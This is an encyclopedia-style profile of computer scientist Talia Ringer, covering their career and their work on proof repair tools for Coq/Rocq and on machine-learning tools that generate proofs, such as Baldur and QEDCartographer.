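# Talia Ringer: Career and Work in Proof Engineering

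## Education, doctoral training and the move to Illinois

Talia Ringer is a computer scientist who builds tools for writing and maintaining machine-checked proofs about software. The Siebel School of Computing and Data Science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign lists them as an assistant professor. Ringer studied mathematics and computer science at the University of Maryland, worked as a software engineer at Amazon for three years, and finished a doctorate at the University of Washington in June 2021.

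Ringer works on proof engineering, the methods and tools for building and maintaining large bodies of machine-checked proof. Most research in the field has been on building proofs, but Ringer's best-known work is on maintaining them, particularly what to do when a change to a program breaks the proofs about it.

### What a proof engineer does

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says for every input, not only the inputs somebody thought to test. Ringer's doctoral thesis, *Proof Repair* (2021), splits the job into three steps: write the program, specify what it means for the program to be correct, and prove that the program meets the specification.

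The engineer does this in a proof assistant, software that automates some of the work of writing a proof and checks the result with a small trusted program called the kernel. Most of Ringer's work uses the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. The engineer types commands called tactics, each of which carries out a proof step, such as splitting a claim into cases. A sequence of tactics is called a proof script. The assistant compiles the script into a proof term, a low-level object that looks much like a program, and the kernel checks the term. Even a complex or buggy tactic does no harm, because the kernel will reject a bad term.

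Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020) work through a small example in *QED at Large*, a survey of the field. The task is to decide whether a string such as "aaab" matches a pattern such as a\*b, which stands for any number of a's followed by a b. The specification is a short set of rules, such as that a single character matches itself and that a string matches a choice between two patterns if it matches either one. The program is a function that takes a pattern and a string. Its type in Coq requires it to return either a proof that the string matches or a proof that it does not, rather than just yes or no. The engineer must also show that the function always terminates. The rules themselves could still contain a mistake, so Ringer and colleagues connect their function to a separate Coq theory of regular languages. An engineer can then translate the function into an ordinary programming language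 and run it.

Real systems are much bigger. One example is seL4, a small general-purpose kernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system (and unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). Gerwin Klein and colleagues wrote it in C and proved in another proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, that it behaves as specified. Among other things, they showed that it enforces access control. The first correctness proofs took about 20 person-years, and by 2014 the specifications and proof scripts ran to 480,000 lines. In the thesis, Ringer puts the whole effort at more than a million lines of proof and over 20 person-years.

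Xavier Leroy verified CompCert, a C compiler, in Coq. Of roughly 35,000 lines in the original development, 13% implemented the compiler and 87% were specifications and proofs. When researchers checked C compilers with a test generator called Csmith, they found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two standard compilers, but none in the verified parts of CompCert.

Those lines also have to be maintained as the software changes. In a well-known 1977 critique of verification, DeMillo and colleagues argued that only a fanatic would spend two or three years verifying a serious piece of software, and only on a promise that the software would stay the same. They saw no reason to think a modified program would be easier to verify than the original. Ringer answers the first objection by citing seL4, adding that either verification has become easier or researchers have become more fanatical. Ringer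 largely concedes the second, acknowledging that even experts sometimes give up when a verified system changes. The thesis is an attempt to address that problem.

### Maryland and Amazon

At Maryland, Ringer did research with two mathematicians, Kasso Okoudjou and Larry Washington, that included linear algebra and cryptology. They took a computing course only to satisfy a breadth requirement, choosing it because physics and statistics scared them more. The mathematics adviser, Ida Chan, persuaded them to take the more advanced sequence, which kept open the option of majoring in computer science. After a Google summer institute, they set out to add a computer science minor, but Brandi Adams persuaded them to make it a second major.

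In their final year Ringer took Jeff Foster's advanced course on programming languages. Foster spent one lecture on the Curry-Howard correspondence, in which a logical statement corresponds to a type and a proof of the statement to a program of that type. The string matcher above depends on this correspondence, since its return type is a statement and it returns a proof. Ringer recalls in the thesis that they did not understand the idea very well at the time but kept coming back to it for years. Their later tools apply it directly, transforming proofs the way a compiler transforms programs.

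Foster became a lasting mentor. Through him, Ringer attended a programming languages conference in Seattle in 2013 and talked to Dan Grossman of the University of Washington, who later became Ringer's doctoral adviser.

Ringer interned at Carr Astronautics and Amazon as a student. After graduating, they worked at Amazon for three years and helped launch Amazon Business. Ringer counts six years of graduate school up to 2021, so they would have received their Maryland degrees around 2012 and started graduate school around 2015.

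Some of Amazon's habits stayed with Ringer. In *Proof Engineering for the People*, an episode of the Building Better Systems podcast from the end of their doctorate, Ringer recalled that Amazon expected engineers to write tests for their own code. Ringer said they would like proofs to become as accessible as tests, but only for more critical programs.

### The doctorate in Seattle

Ringer held a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation and received a P.E.O. Scholar Award, which is given to doctoral students. In 2019 they took part in Rising Stars in EECS, a workshop for people seeking faculty posts in electrical engineering and computer science. Grossman chaired the thesis reading committee, which also included Rastislav Bodik and Zachary Tatlock.

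Ringer's first project was in security rather than proof. Franziska Roesner, a security researcher at Washington, had earlier studied how a phone or computer should give applications access to the user's resources, such as the camera. Prompts interrupt people, and blanket permission at installation gives applications too much access. *User-Driven Access Control* (2012) proposed building the permission into something the user does anyway. For example, the camera comes with its own button, called an access control gadget, which an application can embed in its screen. The application gets access to the camera when the user actually presses the button.

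That design needed support from the operating system. *AUDACIOUS* (Ringer, Grossman and Roesner, 2016) brought the idea to Android without modifying the system. It relied instead on static analysis, which inspects an application's code before it runs, and dynamic analysis, which monitors the application as it runs. This makes deployment easier, since nobody has to wait for a phone maker to adopt a new operating system. The name, one of several acronyms that Grossman devised for Ringer's tools, stands for "Android User-Driven Access Control In Only User Space".

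Ringer then returned to Amazon for a research internship with Serdar Tasiran and Daniel Schwartz-Narbonne. *A Solver-Aided Language for Test Input Generation* (Ringer, Grossman and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting tool, Iorek. Good test inputs are hard to generate because a thousand random strings may all exercise the same few lines of a program. With Iorek, the programmer defines what counts as a meaningful difference between two inputs. A constraint solver, which searches for values satisfying logical conditions, then generates a set of inputs guaranteed to differ from one another in that sense. Data with a recursive structure, such as strings, was the hard part because the number of possible differences is unlimited, so Ringer and colleagues enumerated these differences only up to a bound. They found bugs in real services with Iorek, and building it into a random testing tool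 increased the amount of code the tests covered.

Iorek is used for testing, so it can find bugs but cannot show that there are none. But as in Ringer's later work, a person states precisely what they want and a machine searches for it.

Tatlock did much to turn Ringer toward proofs, teaching them Coq and inspiring the problem that led to their thesis. By their fourth year, Ringer described their research goal as making dependent types accessible to all programmers. Dependent types can mention values, so a programmer can specify "a list of length n" rather than just "a list", and Coq's logic is based on them. The first repair tool, PUMPKIN PATCH, dates from this period.

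On Building Better Systems, Ringer credited the programming languages group at Washington with wanting to build systems people would use, while other places were content with a prototype for a paper. They said this was especially important because proof engineering had few agreed measures of a good tool. Ringer admitted putting off approaching users for months because they lacked confidence.

### San Diego

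Ringer spent most of a year of their doctorate in the ProgSys lab at the University of California San Diego. In an interview for *Ringer seeks to expand upon the impact of being a mentor* (Seidlitz, 2023), they said that their mentors arranged the visit because an unhealthy situation had developed during the doctorate. In San Diego, Ringer became productive again and co-wrote a paper. They later gave the experience as the reason for founding a fellowship for doctoral students in similar trouble.

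The paper is most likely *REPLICA* (2020), which Ringer wrote with Alex Sanchez-Stern, Grossman and the San Diego professor Sorin Lerner. It reports a kind of user study that researchers in the field had rarely tried. About eight Coq users, from intermediate to expert, agreed to let a logging tool record their changes to programs and proofs for a month.

### *QED at Large*

Ringer wrote the survey with Karl Palmskog, Ilya Sergey, Milos Gligoric and Tatlock. It is 180 pages long, including references, and appeared in the journal *Foundations and Trends in Programming Languages* in an issue dated 2019. A free version followed in March 2020. Ringer and colleagues define proof engineering as "software engineering for proofs". They complained that hardly anyone considered it a separate field, because its theories and tools were scattered across many research areas and venues.

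Ringer and colleagues decided what to include using the de Bruijn criterion, which requires a proof assistant to produce proof objects that a small kernel can check. Coq, Isabelle/HOL, HOL Light and Agda meet it. Verifiers and solvers such as Dafny and Z3 do not, and are discussed only where their lessons carry over. Ringer and colleagues were much less strict about sources, citing blog posts, invited talks and workshop papers on equal terms with journal articles. They reasoned that the most famous paper about a large verification project often leaves out how the engineers organised the work.

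The survey opens with the case for the field and the foundations of proof assistants. Its main chapters cover automation, the organisation of large proofs, and day-to-day development, including what happens as proofs age. Ringer and colleagues compare proof engineering with ordinary software engineering throughout, and note where the comparison fails. Software teams rerun their tests after each change, and proof engineers can similarly recheck their lemmas. But software teams also decide which tests to run first by counting the statements each test covers, and a lemma full of conditions and quantifiers has no clear equivalent of a covered statement.

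Ringer and colleagues are ambivalent about POPLmark, a 2005 set of benchmark problems about proving properties of programming languages. The challenge came at the right time, and more than 300 papers cite it. Fifteen solutions are still online, eight of them in Coq. But most of the citing papers focus on one difficulty, how to represent bound variables. Ringer and colleagues conclude that a benchmark can win attention for a field while narrowing it to one hard problem.

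They close with five opportunities for research:

- adapting tools and ideas from software engineering, with maintenance as the area furthest behind
- making proof assistants usable by people without specialist training
- finding out how proof engineers actually work
- verifying whole stacks of software from end to end, including the proof assistants
- trying new applications

Ringer worked directly on several of these. *REPLICA* belongs to the third and proof repair to the first. The fourth shows that even the trusted part of a proof assistant can have bugs. Coq's developers had documented 23 critical bugs in its stable releases, all since fixed. They judged one of them likely to cause trouble by accident and did not determine the risk of some others.

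Under the last heading, the survey returns to DeMillo and colleagues, who had also argued that verification was bound to fail because confidence in a theorem comes from a social process among mathematicians, and program verifiers have no such process. Ringer and colleagues reply with the example of CompCert, which did increase people's confidence. This is a good reply to the prediction of failure, but a weaker one to the point about social process, because part of their evidence for that confidence is that outsiders tested the compiler hard and found no bugs.

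### Illinois

Illinois CS (2021) announced the hiring of Ringer and three others on 28 September 2021, and Ringer started that autumn. Ringer already chaired SIGPLAN-M, a mentoring programme for programming languages researchers.

Their first course, on proof automation, ran in spring 2022 and again that autumn. In autumn 2023 they taught the undergraduate course on programming languages, followed by a reading group on dependent type theory in spring 2024 and a seminar on formal mathematics in autumn 2025. The University of Illinois' spring 2026 listing for *Build your own Proof Assistant* describes a class that builds a proof assistant from scratch, from the logical foundations to the user experience.

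The seminar reflects a widening of Ringer's interests. In July 2023, Ringer joined the online forum of Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians, explaining that they came mainly from the Coq community but had been drawn into discussions about AI for mathematics (Ringer, 2023). The aim stated on Ringer's website is now for mathematicians, "both amateur and professional", as well as programmers, to be able to collaborate on a massive scale without giving up correctness.

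Ringer's research group is the Illinois Theorem Provers lab. Its initials, ITP, also stand for "interactive theorem prover", another term for a proof assistant. Ringer (2025) announced that five new doctoral students would join the lab in autumn 2025. In January 2026 the lab had eight doctoral students and one master's student, and Ringer said it was too big to take on more doctoral students in the next admissions cycle.

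The longer-standing students work on different problems. Cosmo Viola and Max Fan, a former undergraduate, extended proof repair to another class of changes in datatypes. Chris Lam worked with Audrey Seo of the University of Washington on carrying proofs about a program through compilation without first verifying the compiler, which avoids the kind of labour that CompCert required. Hannah Leung, whom Ringer advises jointly with Christopher Fletcher, has worked in Coq on Path ORAM, a technique that hides which parts of memory a program is reading. The other doctoral students are Trey Plante, Eric Paul, Jamie Fulford, Jasper Lee and Kevin Fisher, and Priyam Sahoo is the master's student.

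Tom Reichel, a master's student in Ringer's lab who finished in 2024, built a prototype search engine that finds Coq results from questions in plain English. Dylan Zhang, whom Ringer advised with Maxim Raginsky until 2024, studied how well transformers, the networks behind large language models, learn to imitate recursive programs. Kiran Gopinathan was a postdoctoral researcher in the lab from 2024 to 2025.

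## Proof repair, from the doctoral thesis to the 2026 theory

A proof can break even when its theorem is still true. In the thesis, Ringer demonstrates this with zip, a function that combines two lists into one list of pairs. An engineer has proved that if the two inputs have the same length, the output has that length too. The engineer then changes zip to return an empty list when the lengths differ, instead of dropping the surplus elements. The theorem still holds because it concerns only lists of equal length, but the proof script fails because its tactics followed the structure of the old function. Other proofs about zip may fail in the same way.

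Changing a specification can cause similar problems. Suppose the engineer strengthens the theorem to say that the output is always as long as the shorter input. A lemma that relied on the old statement now fails. The engineer can patch its proof or strengthen the lemma as well, but strengthening it may break the proofs that depend on it.

Ordinary proof automation uses only the current program and goal, so it searches for a proof from scratch even if a working proof existed before the last edit. Ringer's thesis is that a tool can extract information from an edit and use it to fix other proofs that the same edit broke. Ringer's tools compare the old and new versions of a program, specification or proof, and use the difference to transform proof terms.

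They work on proof terms because scripts leave too much out. Each tactic searches for its step, so two identical scripts can compile to different terms, whereas a term contains every step and its type. This extra detail also makes up for the lack of tests. Tools that repair ordinary programs often run tests to see whether a candidate fix is nearly right. Nobody can run a proof that way, and there is no natural measure of a nearly correct proof, but the kernel can confirm that a finished proof is correct.

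### PUMPKIN PATCH and DEVOID

A change to Coq motivated the first tool. For version 8.7, a developer redefined the function that converts integers to real numbers, which broke 18 proofs in the standard library and many more in other people's projects. The developer wrote a lemma relating the old definition to the new one and used it to fix most of the library's broken proofs. Outside users did not know about the lemma and had to work out what had changed.

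Ringer built PUMPKIN PATCH (2018) with Nathaniel Yazdani, John Leo and Grossman to extract such a fix automatically. The engineer repairs one proof by hand, and the tool searches for a patch that will work on other proofs. In Ringer's small example, an old theorem states that if n ≤ m and m ≤ p, then n ≤ p + 1. The new theorem has the stronger conclusion n ≤ p. Proofs that applied the old theorem now fail, because they need the weaker conclusion.

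The scripts for the two theorems are identical, but the proof terms differ. Both are proofs by induction, so PUMPKIN PATCH compares them case by case. In the base case it finds a step that turns a proof of n ≤ m into a proof of n ≤ m + 1. The engineer needs this step for p instead of m, so the tool generalises it to any number and then applies it to p. The result is a function from proofs of n ≤ p to proofs of n ≤ p + 1, which the engineer can use wherever the old theorem appeared.

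The prototype could not handle changes that add, remove or rearrange hypotheses, and it did little to apply the patches it found. Ringer tested it on past changes to real projects, so the results show that it could have saved work on a few small proofs written in a fixed style.

DEVOID (2019), by the same four people, handled changes to datatypes related by algebraic ornaments, where one datatype is another with extra information in its type. The standard example is a list and a vector, which is a list whose type records its length. DEVOID could carry functions and proofs from lists to vectors of some length, but the engineer still had to show that a vector had one particular length. Ringer later generalised the tool and retired its name.

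### What REPLICA found

*REPLICA* logged eight Coq users for a month, giving Ringer evidence of the changes people make. Many were repetitive. One expert wrapped two arguments of a lemma in the same extra term, then made similar edits to 10 other definitions and lemmas. That change broke five lemmas, and the expert gave up on the proofs of four of them.

In 75% of cases, participants fixed a broken proof by going back to something earlier, such as a specification, so maintenance was hard to separate from development. Tavante (2021) pointed out in a review of earlier user studies that the sample is small. The later study *QED in Context* observed 30 people at work in Rocq and Lean.

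### Swapping two constructors with PUMPKIN Pi

*Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2021) introduced PUMPKIN Pi, the most developed of the tools. It repairs proofs after any datatype change that a type equivalence describes. A type equivalence is a pair of functions that convert between two datatypes and undo each other.

Their opening example is about as small as a change can be. A Coq list has two constructors, which are the basic ways of building one: nil is the empty list, and cons puts an element in front of an existing list. The engineer swaps the order in which the definition gives them. This breaks the standard library's proof of a lemma about joining lists (++) and reversing them (rev):

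rev (x ++ y) = rev y ++ rev x

The proof is by induction on x, with a second induction on y inside it. Its script handles nil before cons, as in the old definition. After the swap, Coq presents the cons case first, and the script runs the wrong tactics on it. The script's six lines have 720 possible orders, and even the right order fails unless the names it gives to the parts of each case move too.

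The engineer instead runs a single repair command naming the old type, the new type and the lemma. PUMPKIN Pi then goes through three steps: configure, transform and decompile.

To configure itself, the tool compares the two definitions and matches nil with nil and cons with cons. It builds functions that convert old lists to new ones and back, and proves that each undoes the other. It also gives the two types a common interface, in which nil is constructor 0 and cons is constructor 1, whatever their order in each definition, and induction takes the nil case first.

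The transformation is easiest to follow on ++, which the lemma mentions. The old definition recurses on the first list. If that list is nil, the result is the second list. Otherwise, the result is the first list's first element, followed by the result of joining the rest of that list to the second. PUMPKIN Pi rewrites this definition in terms of the common interface, replaces the old type's half of the interface with the new type's half, and then simplifies the definition, which puts the cases into the new order. The tool does the same to rev, the two lemmas that the proof cites, and the proof itself.

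This produces a new proof term, but engineers maintain proof scripts. RanDair Porter, who joined the project as an undergraduate, wrote a prototype decompiler that turns the term back into tactics. It suggests the induction tactic where the term uses an induction principle, and a rewrite where the term uses an equality. If nothing better fits, it uses a tactic that gives Coq the rest of the term directly, and that term is usually unreadable. A second pass tidies the script and can reuse tactics from the old one.

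The suggested script for the lemma about reversal works without changes. Other suggested scripts may need adjusting, because Ringer and colleagues preferred readable scripts over unreadable ones that always work. The engineer can always use the checked term directly. PUMPKIN Pi can also repair the standard library's whole list module with one command, after which the engineer can delete the old list type.

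### The four parts of a configuration

An easier way to reuse a proof across a type equivalence is to convert between the two types. Suppose an engineer replaces unary numbers, which count up from zero one step at a time, with binary ones. The engineer can keep every old function unchanged by converting its binary inputs to unary, running it, and converting the result back. But then the unary type has to stay in the project forever.

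PUMPKIN Pi avoids this by splitting the equivalence into pieces that mention only the old type and pieces that mention only the new one. This split form is the configuration, and it has four parts for each type:

- DepConstr gives the ways of building a value.
- DepElim gives the induction principle, which is also how functions take a value apart.
- Iota describes what happens when the induction principle meets a value built by one of the constructors.
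- Eta describes how to expand a value into a constructor applied to its parts.

The constructors in a configuration need not be those in the datatype's definition. Binary numbers have no "add one" constructor, so the engineer supplies an ordinary function that adds one.

Iota is necessary because Coq has two kinds of equality. Some equations hold by computation alone, and Coq accepts them without a proof. The equation (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 holds this way for unary numbers, but it needs a proof for binary numbers when addition is defined through the configuration. An old proof may use this equation without stating it, so a direct translation would fail. Iota lets the tool insert the missing step.

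Once the old proof is written in terms of these parts, repair replaces each old part with its new counterpart. The result contains no conversion function, so nothing in it refers to the old type. Ringer and colleagues proved in Coq that every type equivalence yields a configuration. But many equivalences can fit the same change, and only the engineer knows which one is intended.

### The eight case studies

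PUMPKIN Pi can find configurations automatically for four classes of change. For others, the engineer has to write the configuration. Ringer and colleagues tried both approaches:

| Change | Configuration | Effect on working time |
|---|---|---|
| Lists to vectors of some length | Automatic | Hours, for proofs the team had found too hard to write by hand |
| Lists to vectors of a particular length | Automatic | Hours, after days of struggling by hand |
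| Tuples to records with named fields | Automatic | Savings after an initial investment, according to an industrial user |
| Reordering the constructors of a small programming language | Automatic | No difference, since the old tactics would also have worked |
| Adding a constructor to that language | Partly automatic | No saving |
| Merging two constructors into one with a true-or-false argument | Manual | Minutes saved |
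| Swapping two hypotheses | Manual | No saving |
| Unary to binary numbers | Manual | About the same as existing manual repairs |

The industrial user, a proof engineer at Galois, was verifying an implementation of the handshake that opens a secure TLS connection. Galois had its own verification language, but the language's constraint solvers sometimes got stuck, so the company built a compiler from the language to Coq, where people could finish the proofs by hand. The compiler's output was hard to work with, partly because it used tuples with unnamed fields. The engineer used PUMPKIN Pi to convert this output to readable records, wrote proofs about the records, and used the tool again to turn them into proofs about the original output.

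This engineer would rarely wait more than ten seconds for a result, so Ringer and colleagues added caching, which made the tool fast enough for a code base with tens of thousands of lines. This is the best evidence that PUMPKIN Pi is useful outside a laboratory, but it comes from one person. Most of the other judgements about time are the developers' own, and none of the case studies compares engineers using the tool with engineers working without it.

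In the manual cases, writing a configuration could be quick, but for unary and binary numbers the team also had to annotate the old proofs to show where Iota applied. Adding a constructor produced functions that behaved correctly but ran less efficiently than hand-written ones.

PUMPKIN Pi also needs an equivalence between types. Some changes that add or remove information can be recast as equivalences between more detailed types. But the change to zip altered what a function does and left its datatypes the same, so a tool for datatype changes has no datatype change to work from.

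### Repair when several values mean the same thing

At Illinois, Viola, Fan and Ringer extended the tool to handle some changes in behaviour (*Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences*, 2025). Their clearest example is a queue. A simple version keeps its elements in one list, adding at the front and removing from the back, so each removal has to go through the whole list. A faster version adds to one list and removes from a second. When the second list is empty, the elements of the first are moved into it in reverse order. Removal then takes constant time on average over a series of operations.

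The two versions are not equivalent as they stand, because many pairs of lists represent the same queue. A mathematician would use a quotient, which treats these pairs as equal. Rocq has no quotient types, and adding them would require an axiom that blocks computation and that every plugin user would have to accept. Viola and colleagues instead used setoids, which are types paired with a relation that specifies which values count as equal.

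Rocq lets an engineer replace a term with an equal one anywhere, but it doesn't automatically allow this for terms linked only by a user-defined relation. The engineer must first prove that each function involved respects the relation, meaning that related inputs give related outputs. The extension generates many of these proofs. In the queue example, it generated them for the functions that add and remove elements but failed on two helper functions, which Viola and colleagues handled themselves.

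Viola and colleagues also repaired proofs about two representations of the integers and two of polynomials. The repaired functions still follow the structure of the old type, so the repaired removal function for queues was slow. They wrote a fast version by hand and proved that it gives equivalent results, so an engineer can transfer the repaired theorems to it. Another Rocq tool, Trocq, can carry proofs across a wider range of relations, but it leaves the old type in the project.

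The kernel checks that a repaired proof proves its new statement, but not that the new statement is the right translation of the old one. In 2021, Ringer and colleagues defined correct translation using univalence, a principle under which equivalent types are equal. Rocq does not include univalence, so they could not fully prove correctness there. Viola and colleagues used Cubical Agda, a proof assistant in which univalence is a theorem. They did the repairs by hand and proved, for one small example, that their translations of addition and the proof of its commutativity were correct. These were the first such proofs inside a proof assistant, though the method does not yet produce them automatically.

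### What a configuration is

In October 2026, Ringer and three of their students worked out the theory with G.A. Kavvos of the University of Bristol. *Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences* (Plante, Paul and colleagues, 2026) proved that a configuration is an algebra isomorphism.

An algebra here is a type with an interpretation of a fixed set of constructors. For natural numbers, the constructors are a starting value and a step. Unary and binary numbers both form algebras with zero and "add one". The type with only the values true and false also forms an algebra, with true as the starting value and "not" as the step.

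A structure-preserving map between algebras sends the starting value of the first to the starting value of the second, and each step in the first to a step in the second. There is exactly one such map from the unary numbers to any other algebra, because the number n must go to the value reached by taking n steps from the start. In the true-or-false algebra, for example, even numbers go to true and odd numbers to false. An algebra with exactly one such map to every other is called initial, and the binary numbers are initial too.

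It follows that there is exactly one structure-preserving map from unary to binary and one back. Converting a unary number to binary and back is a structure-preserving map from the unary numbers to themselves. So is leaving every number unchanged, and since only one such map exists, the round trip must return every number unchanged. The same argument works starting from binary, so the two types match in exactly one way that respects the constructors. A configuration consists of two initial algebras for the same constructors, and this match is the algebra isomorphism between them. The result depends on the choice of constructors, so the engineer must still judge which ones will give a useful repair.

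The theory also explains why the old type disappears. A recursive function has two ingredients: data γ describing what to do for each constructor, and a general recursion operator, called fold, for the type. If C is the old type, D the new type and φ the conversion from C to D, then

fold_C γ = fold_D γ ∘ φ

Both sides are structure-preserving maps out of C, so they must be equal. To repair the function, a tool keeps γ and replaces C's fold with D's. For a function that tests whether a number is zero, γ is "true at the start, false after any step", which mentions neither type. If γ does mention the old type's constructors or folds, the tool can replace those in the same way. Plante and colleagues had already proved this equation when they asked the AI model Claude whether any of their results could give a crisp explanation of how repair eliminates old types. Claude pointed to this equation.

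Plante and colleagues don't need univalence because they apply the conversion φ explicitly instead of treating the two types as equal. For datatypes like these, the only axiom they need is function extensionality, which makes two functions equal if they agree on every input.

The earlier justification for repair does not apply to Lean, whose logic contradicts univalence, but the new one does. In Lean, any two proofs of the same equation are equal, whereas univalence gives two different proofs that the type of true and false equals itself, one that leaves the values alone and one that swaps them. Plante and colleagues checked their results in Agda and did not build a tool for Lean.

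Plante and colleagues also did not verify PUMPKIN Pi. Their theorems cover configurations, but not the syntactic transformations that a tool performs on proof terms, decompilation, or repair by language models. A Lean tool would still need a way to recognise the parts of a configuration in real proofs, which caused trouble in the manual case studies. But it could use a simpler configuration, because Plante and colleagues proved that Eta follows from the other three parts. Viola and colleagues had suspected that Eta was unnecessary.

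Plante and colleagues also extended the theory to coinductive types, which no existing repair tool supports. These types describe potentially endless data, such as a stream of numbers. A program cannot read a whole stream, so it observes the first element and then the rest. One library might provide these observations as two separate operations, and another as a single operation that returns both. To define configurations for this kind of change, they reversed the direction of the maps in their theory, and they worked through the stream example in Cubical Agda.

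## Machine learning for proofs at Illinois

PUMPKIN Pi transforms proofs by fixed rules. At Illinois, Ringer has also worked on tools that learn from existing proofs and write new ones.

Proof assistants suit machine learning because a model can guess at a proof and the kernel will catch any mistakes, whereas somebody has to find the subtle mistakes a language model may make in ordinary code. A tool can generate 64 candidate proofs of a theorem and keep the one that passes, even if the other 63 are nonsense. Proof assistants also let people leave gaps in unfinished work, using commands such as Isabelle's "sorry", so the tool must throw out any candidate that contains one.

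But the kernel only checks that a proof establishes its theorem, and the theorem may be the wrong one. Suppose an engineer specifies only that a sorting function's output must be in order. A function that always returns the empty list meets this specification, and the kernel would accept a proof of that. The tools below all take the theorem as given.

### Baldur

Before 2023, most machine learning tools for proofs predicted one step at a time. The tool ran each predicted step in the proof assistant, read the remaining goals, and used the model to predict the next step. This produced a tree of partial proofs for the tool to search. It also required constant communication between the model, which ran on specialised chips, and the proof assistant, which ran on ordinary ones.

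In *Baldur* (2023), Emily First and Yuriy Brun of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Markus Rabe of Google, and Ringer introduced a tool that generates a whole proof at once from the statement of the theorem, without a search. They took Minerva, a language model that Google had trained on mathematics, and trained it further on theorems and human-written proofs in Isabelle/HOL. For a new theorem, Baldur typically generates 16 or 64 candidate proofs, and Isabelle checks them.

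One of their examples concerns a function f with f(0) = 0 and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). The theorem is that applying f to a sum gives the same result as applying f to each term and then adding. The human proof treats finite and infinite sets of terms separately and uses induction for the finite case. Baldur produced a two-line proof using an induction rule that covers both cases. Isabelle's standard automation, Sledgehammer, cannot prove this theorem by default because the proof needs induction.

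If Isabelle rejects a candidate, Baldur can pass the theorem, the failed proof and the error message to a second model, which writes a new proof. In another attempt at the same theorem, for example, Baldur began an induction without separating the two cases, and Isabelle returned an error because it could not determine which induction rule to use on line 1. To train the second model, First and colleagues ran the original model on the theorems it had been trained on and paired each failed proof with the human-written one. They call this proof repair, but unlike in Ringer's earlier work, the failed proof had never worked.

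The test set contained 6,336 theorems from PISA, a dataset drawn from Isabelle's library and a large public archive of Isabelle proofs. Baldur proved the following shares of them:

| Version of Baldur | 16 attempts per theorem | 64 attempts per theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 34.8% | 40.7% |
| 8 billion parameters, with repair | 36.3% | Not reported |
| 8 billion parameters, with the preceding text of the file | 40.9% | 47.5% |
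| 62 billion parameters, with the preceding text of the file | 42.2% | 47.9% |

The version with repair split its attempts evenly between writing new proofs and fixing them, so the comparison at 16 attempts is fair. The gain is only 1.5 percentage points, but a control experiment shows that it came from the error message. First and colleagues trained another repair model that received the failed proof without the error message, and it did no better than the same effort spent on new attempts.

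Giving Baldur the preceding text of the file helped much more. First and colleagues looked at five theorems that Baldur had proved only with this text, and in three of them it had copied and adapted a nearby proof. This is useful to an engineer in the middle of a project but would help less at the start of a new one. The test did not measure that second situation, because PISA assigns theorems to the training and test sets at random, so a test theorem's neighbours may be in the training set. Minerva's original training data may also have included some of the test proofs.

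Thor, a rival tool that combined a smaller language model with search and Sledgehammer, proved 57.0% of its test theorems, more than any single version of Baldur. Together, the two tools proved 65.7%, so Baldur found proofs that Thor missed. ESEC/FSE, a large software engineering conference, named *Baldur* one of its 12 distinguished papers (*Awards*, 2023).

### Better search

A model that writes a whole proof at once generates the tenth step without access to the goals that remain after the ninth. Step-by-step search supplies those goals, and Ringer worked on improving this kind of search both before and after Baldur.

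One improvement was to use the names in the code, which engineers choose to be informative. Variables called hd and tl, for example, consistently refer to the head and tail of a list. Earlier tools often discarded names or kept only the most common ones, and the developers of one tool had worried that a variable called x would give the model no useful information. *Passport* (Sanchez-Stern, First and colleagues, 2022) gave the model three kinds of information about a name: whether it belongs to a definition, a variable or a constructor; its parts, such as pos, nat and Mult in posnatMult; and the file and module containing the definition.

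They tested this on CoqGym, a benchmark built from 124 open-source Coq projects. Three earlier tools together proved 1,259 of the 10,782 test theorems. Adding versions of those tools that used Passport's information about names raised the total to 1,820, a 45% increase.

Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues (2024) studied how to choose which partial proof to extend in *QEDCartographer*, a tool they presented at a software engineering conference in 2025. Their example is the theorem that n + 0 = n for every natural number n, whose proof needs induction. An earlier tool, Proverbot9001, follows the most probable tactic first. Here that is "intros", which only introduces n, and Proverbot9001 can run out of time on that branch before it tries induction.

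QEDCartographer instead estimates how long the finished proof would be. It estimates 4 steps for a proof that starts with "intros" and 6 for one that starts with induction, so it also tries "intros" first. But after that tactic, its estimate for the best continuation is 6.1 steps, so it switches to induction and finds the proof.

Sanchez-Stern and colleagues trained the estimator by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. A proof assistant confirms success only at the end, so a program that never finishes a proof has nothing to learn from. Extra rewards along the way can teach the wrong behavior. For example, a program rewarded for simplifying goals may learn to use a tactic that replaces any goal with "False", which is very simple but usually impossible to prove.

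Their solution uses the way proofs branch. A goal that is k steps from completion has the value γᵏ, where γ is a number slightly below 1, such as 0.9. If a tactic splits a goal into subgoals g₁, g₂ and so on, the values of the subgoals multiply:

V(goal) = max γ · V(g₁) · V(g₂) · …

The maximum is over the available tactics. In the example, induction leaves one subgoal that is 1 step from completion and another that is 5 steps away. Their combined value is γ · γ⁵ = γ⁶, which matches the 6 remaining steps. A tactic that finishes a goal leaves no subgoals, so the goal gets the value γ without any separate reward. The program can therefore learn from each completed branch, even if the whole proof fails.

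QEDCartographer proved 21.4% of the CoqGym test theorems, compared with 19.8% for Proverbot9001. On theorems that both tools proved, its proofs were 26% shorter on average and it found them 27% faster. The gain in theorems proved is modest, but other search tools could use the same method.

### Dividing a proof into parts

*Cobblestone* (Kasibatla, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that a failed proof often contains parts that work. It combines whole-proof generation with information about the goals. The final version of the paper appeared at a conference in April 2026.

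Cobblestone first tries CoqHammer, which uses conventional solvers. If that fails, a language model writes four whole proofs. Coq normally stops at the first error, so Cobblestone replaces the failing step and the rest of its branch with a placeholder, then checks the next branch. It keeps the valid proofs of subgoals and repeats the process on each remaining subgoal. Coq accepts the assembled proof only when no placeholders are left.

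In one example about graphs, the model's proof correctly split the theorem into two subgoals but failed to prove either. Cobblestone kept the split and proved one subgoal with CoqHammer alone. It proved the other by combining the beginning of a new proof from the model with a call to CoqHammer.

Kasibatla and colleagues tested the tool with a 2023 version of GPT-4 on samples of 100 theorems. The tool proved 48% of the sample from CoqGym and 38% of the sample from a verified graph-colouring algorithm. The graph-colouring project began after the cutoff date for GPT-4's training data, so the model could not have memorised its proofs. PALM, a rival tool also based on a language model, proved 52% of the CoqGym sample and 30% of the graph-colouring sample.

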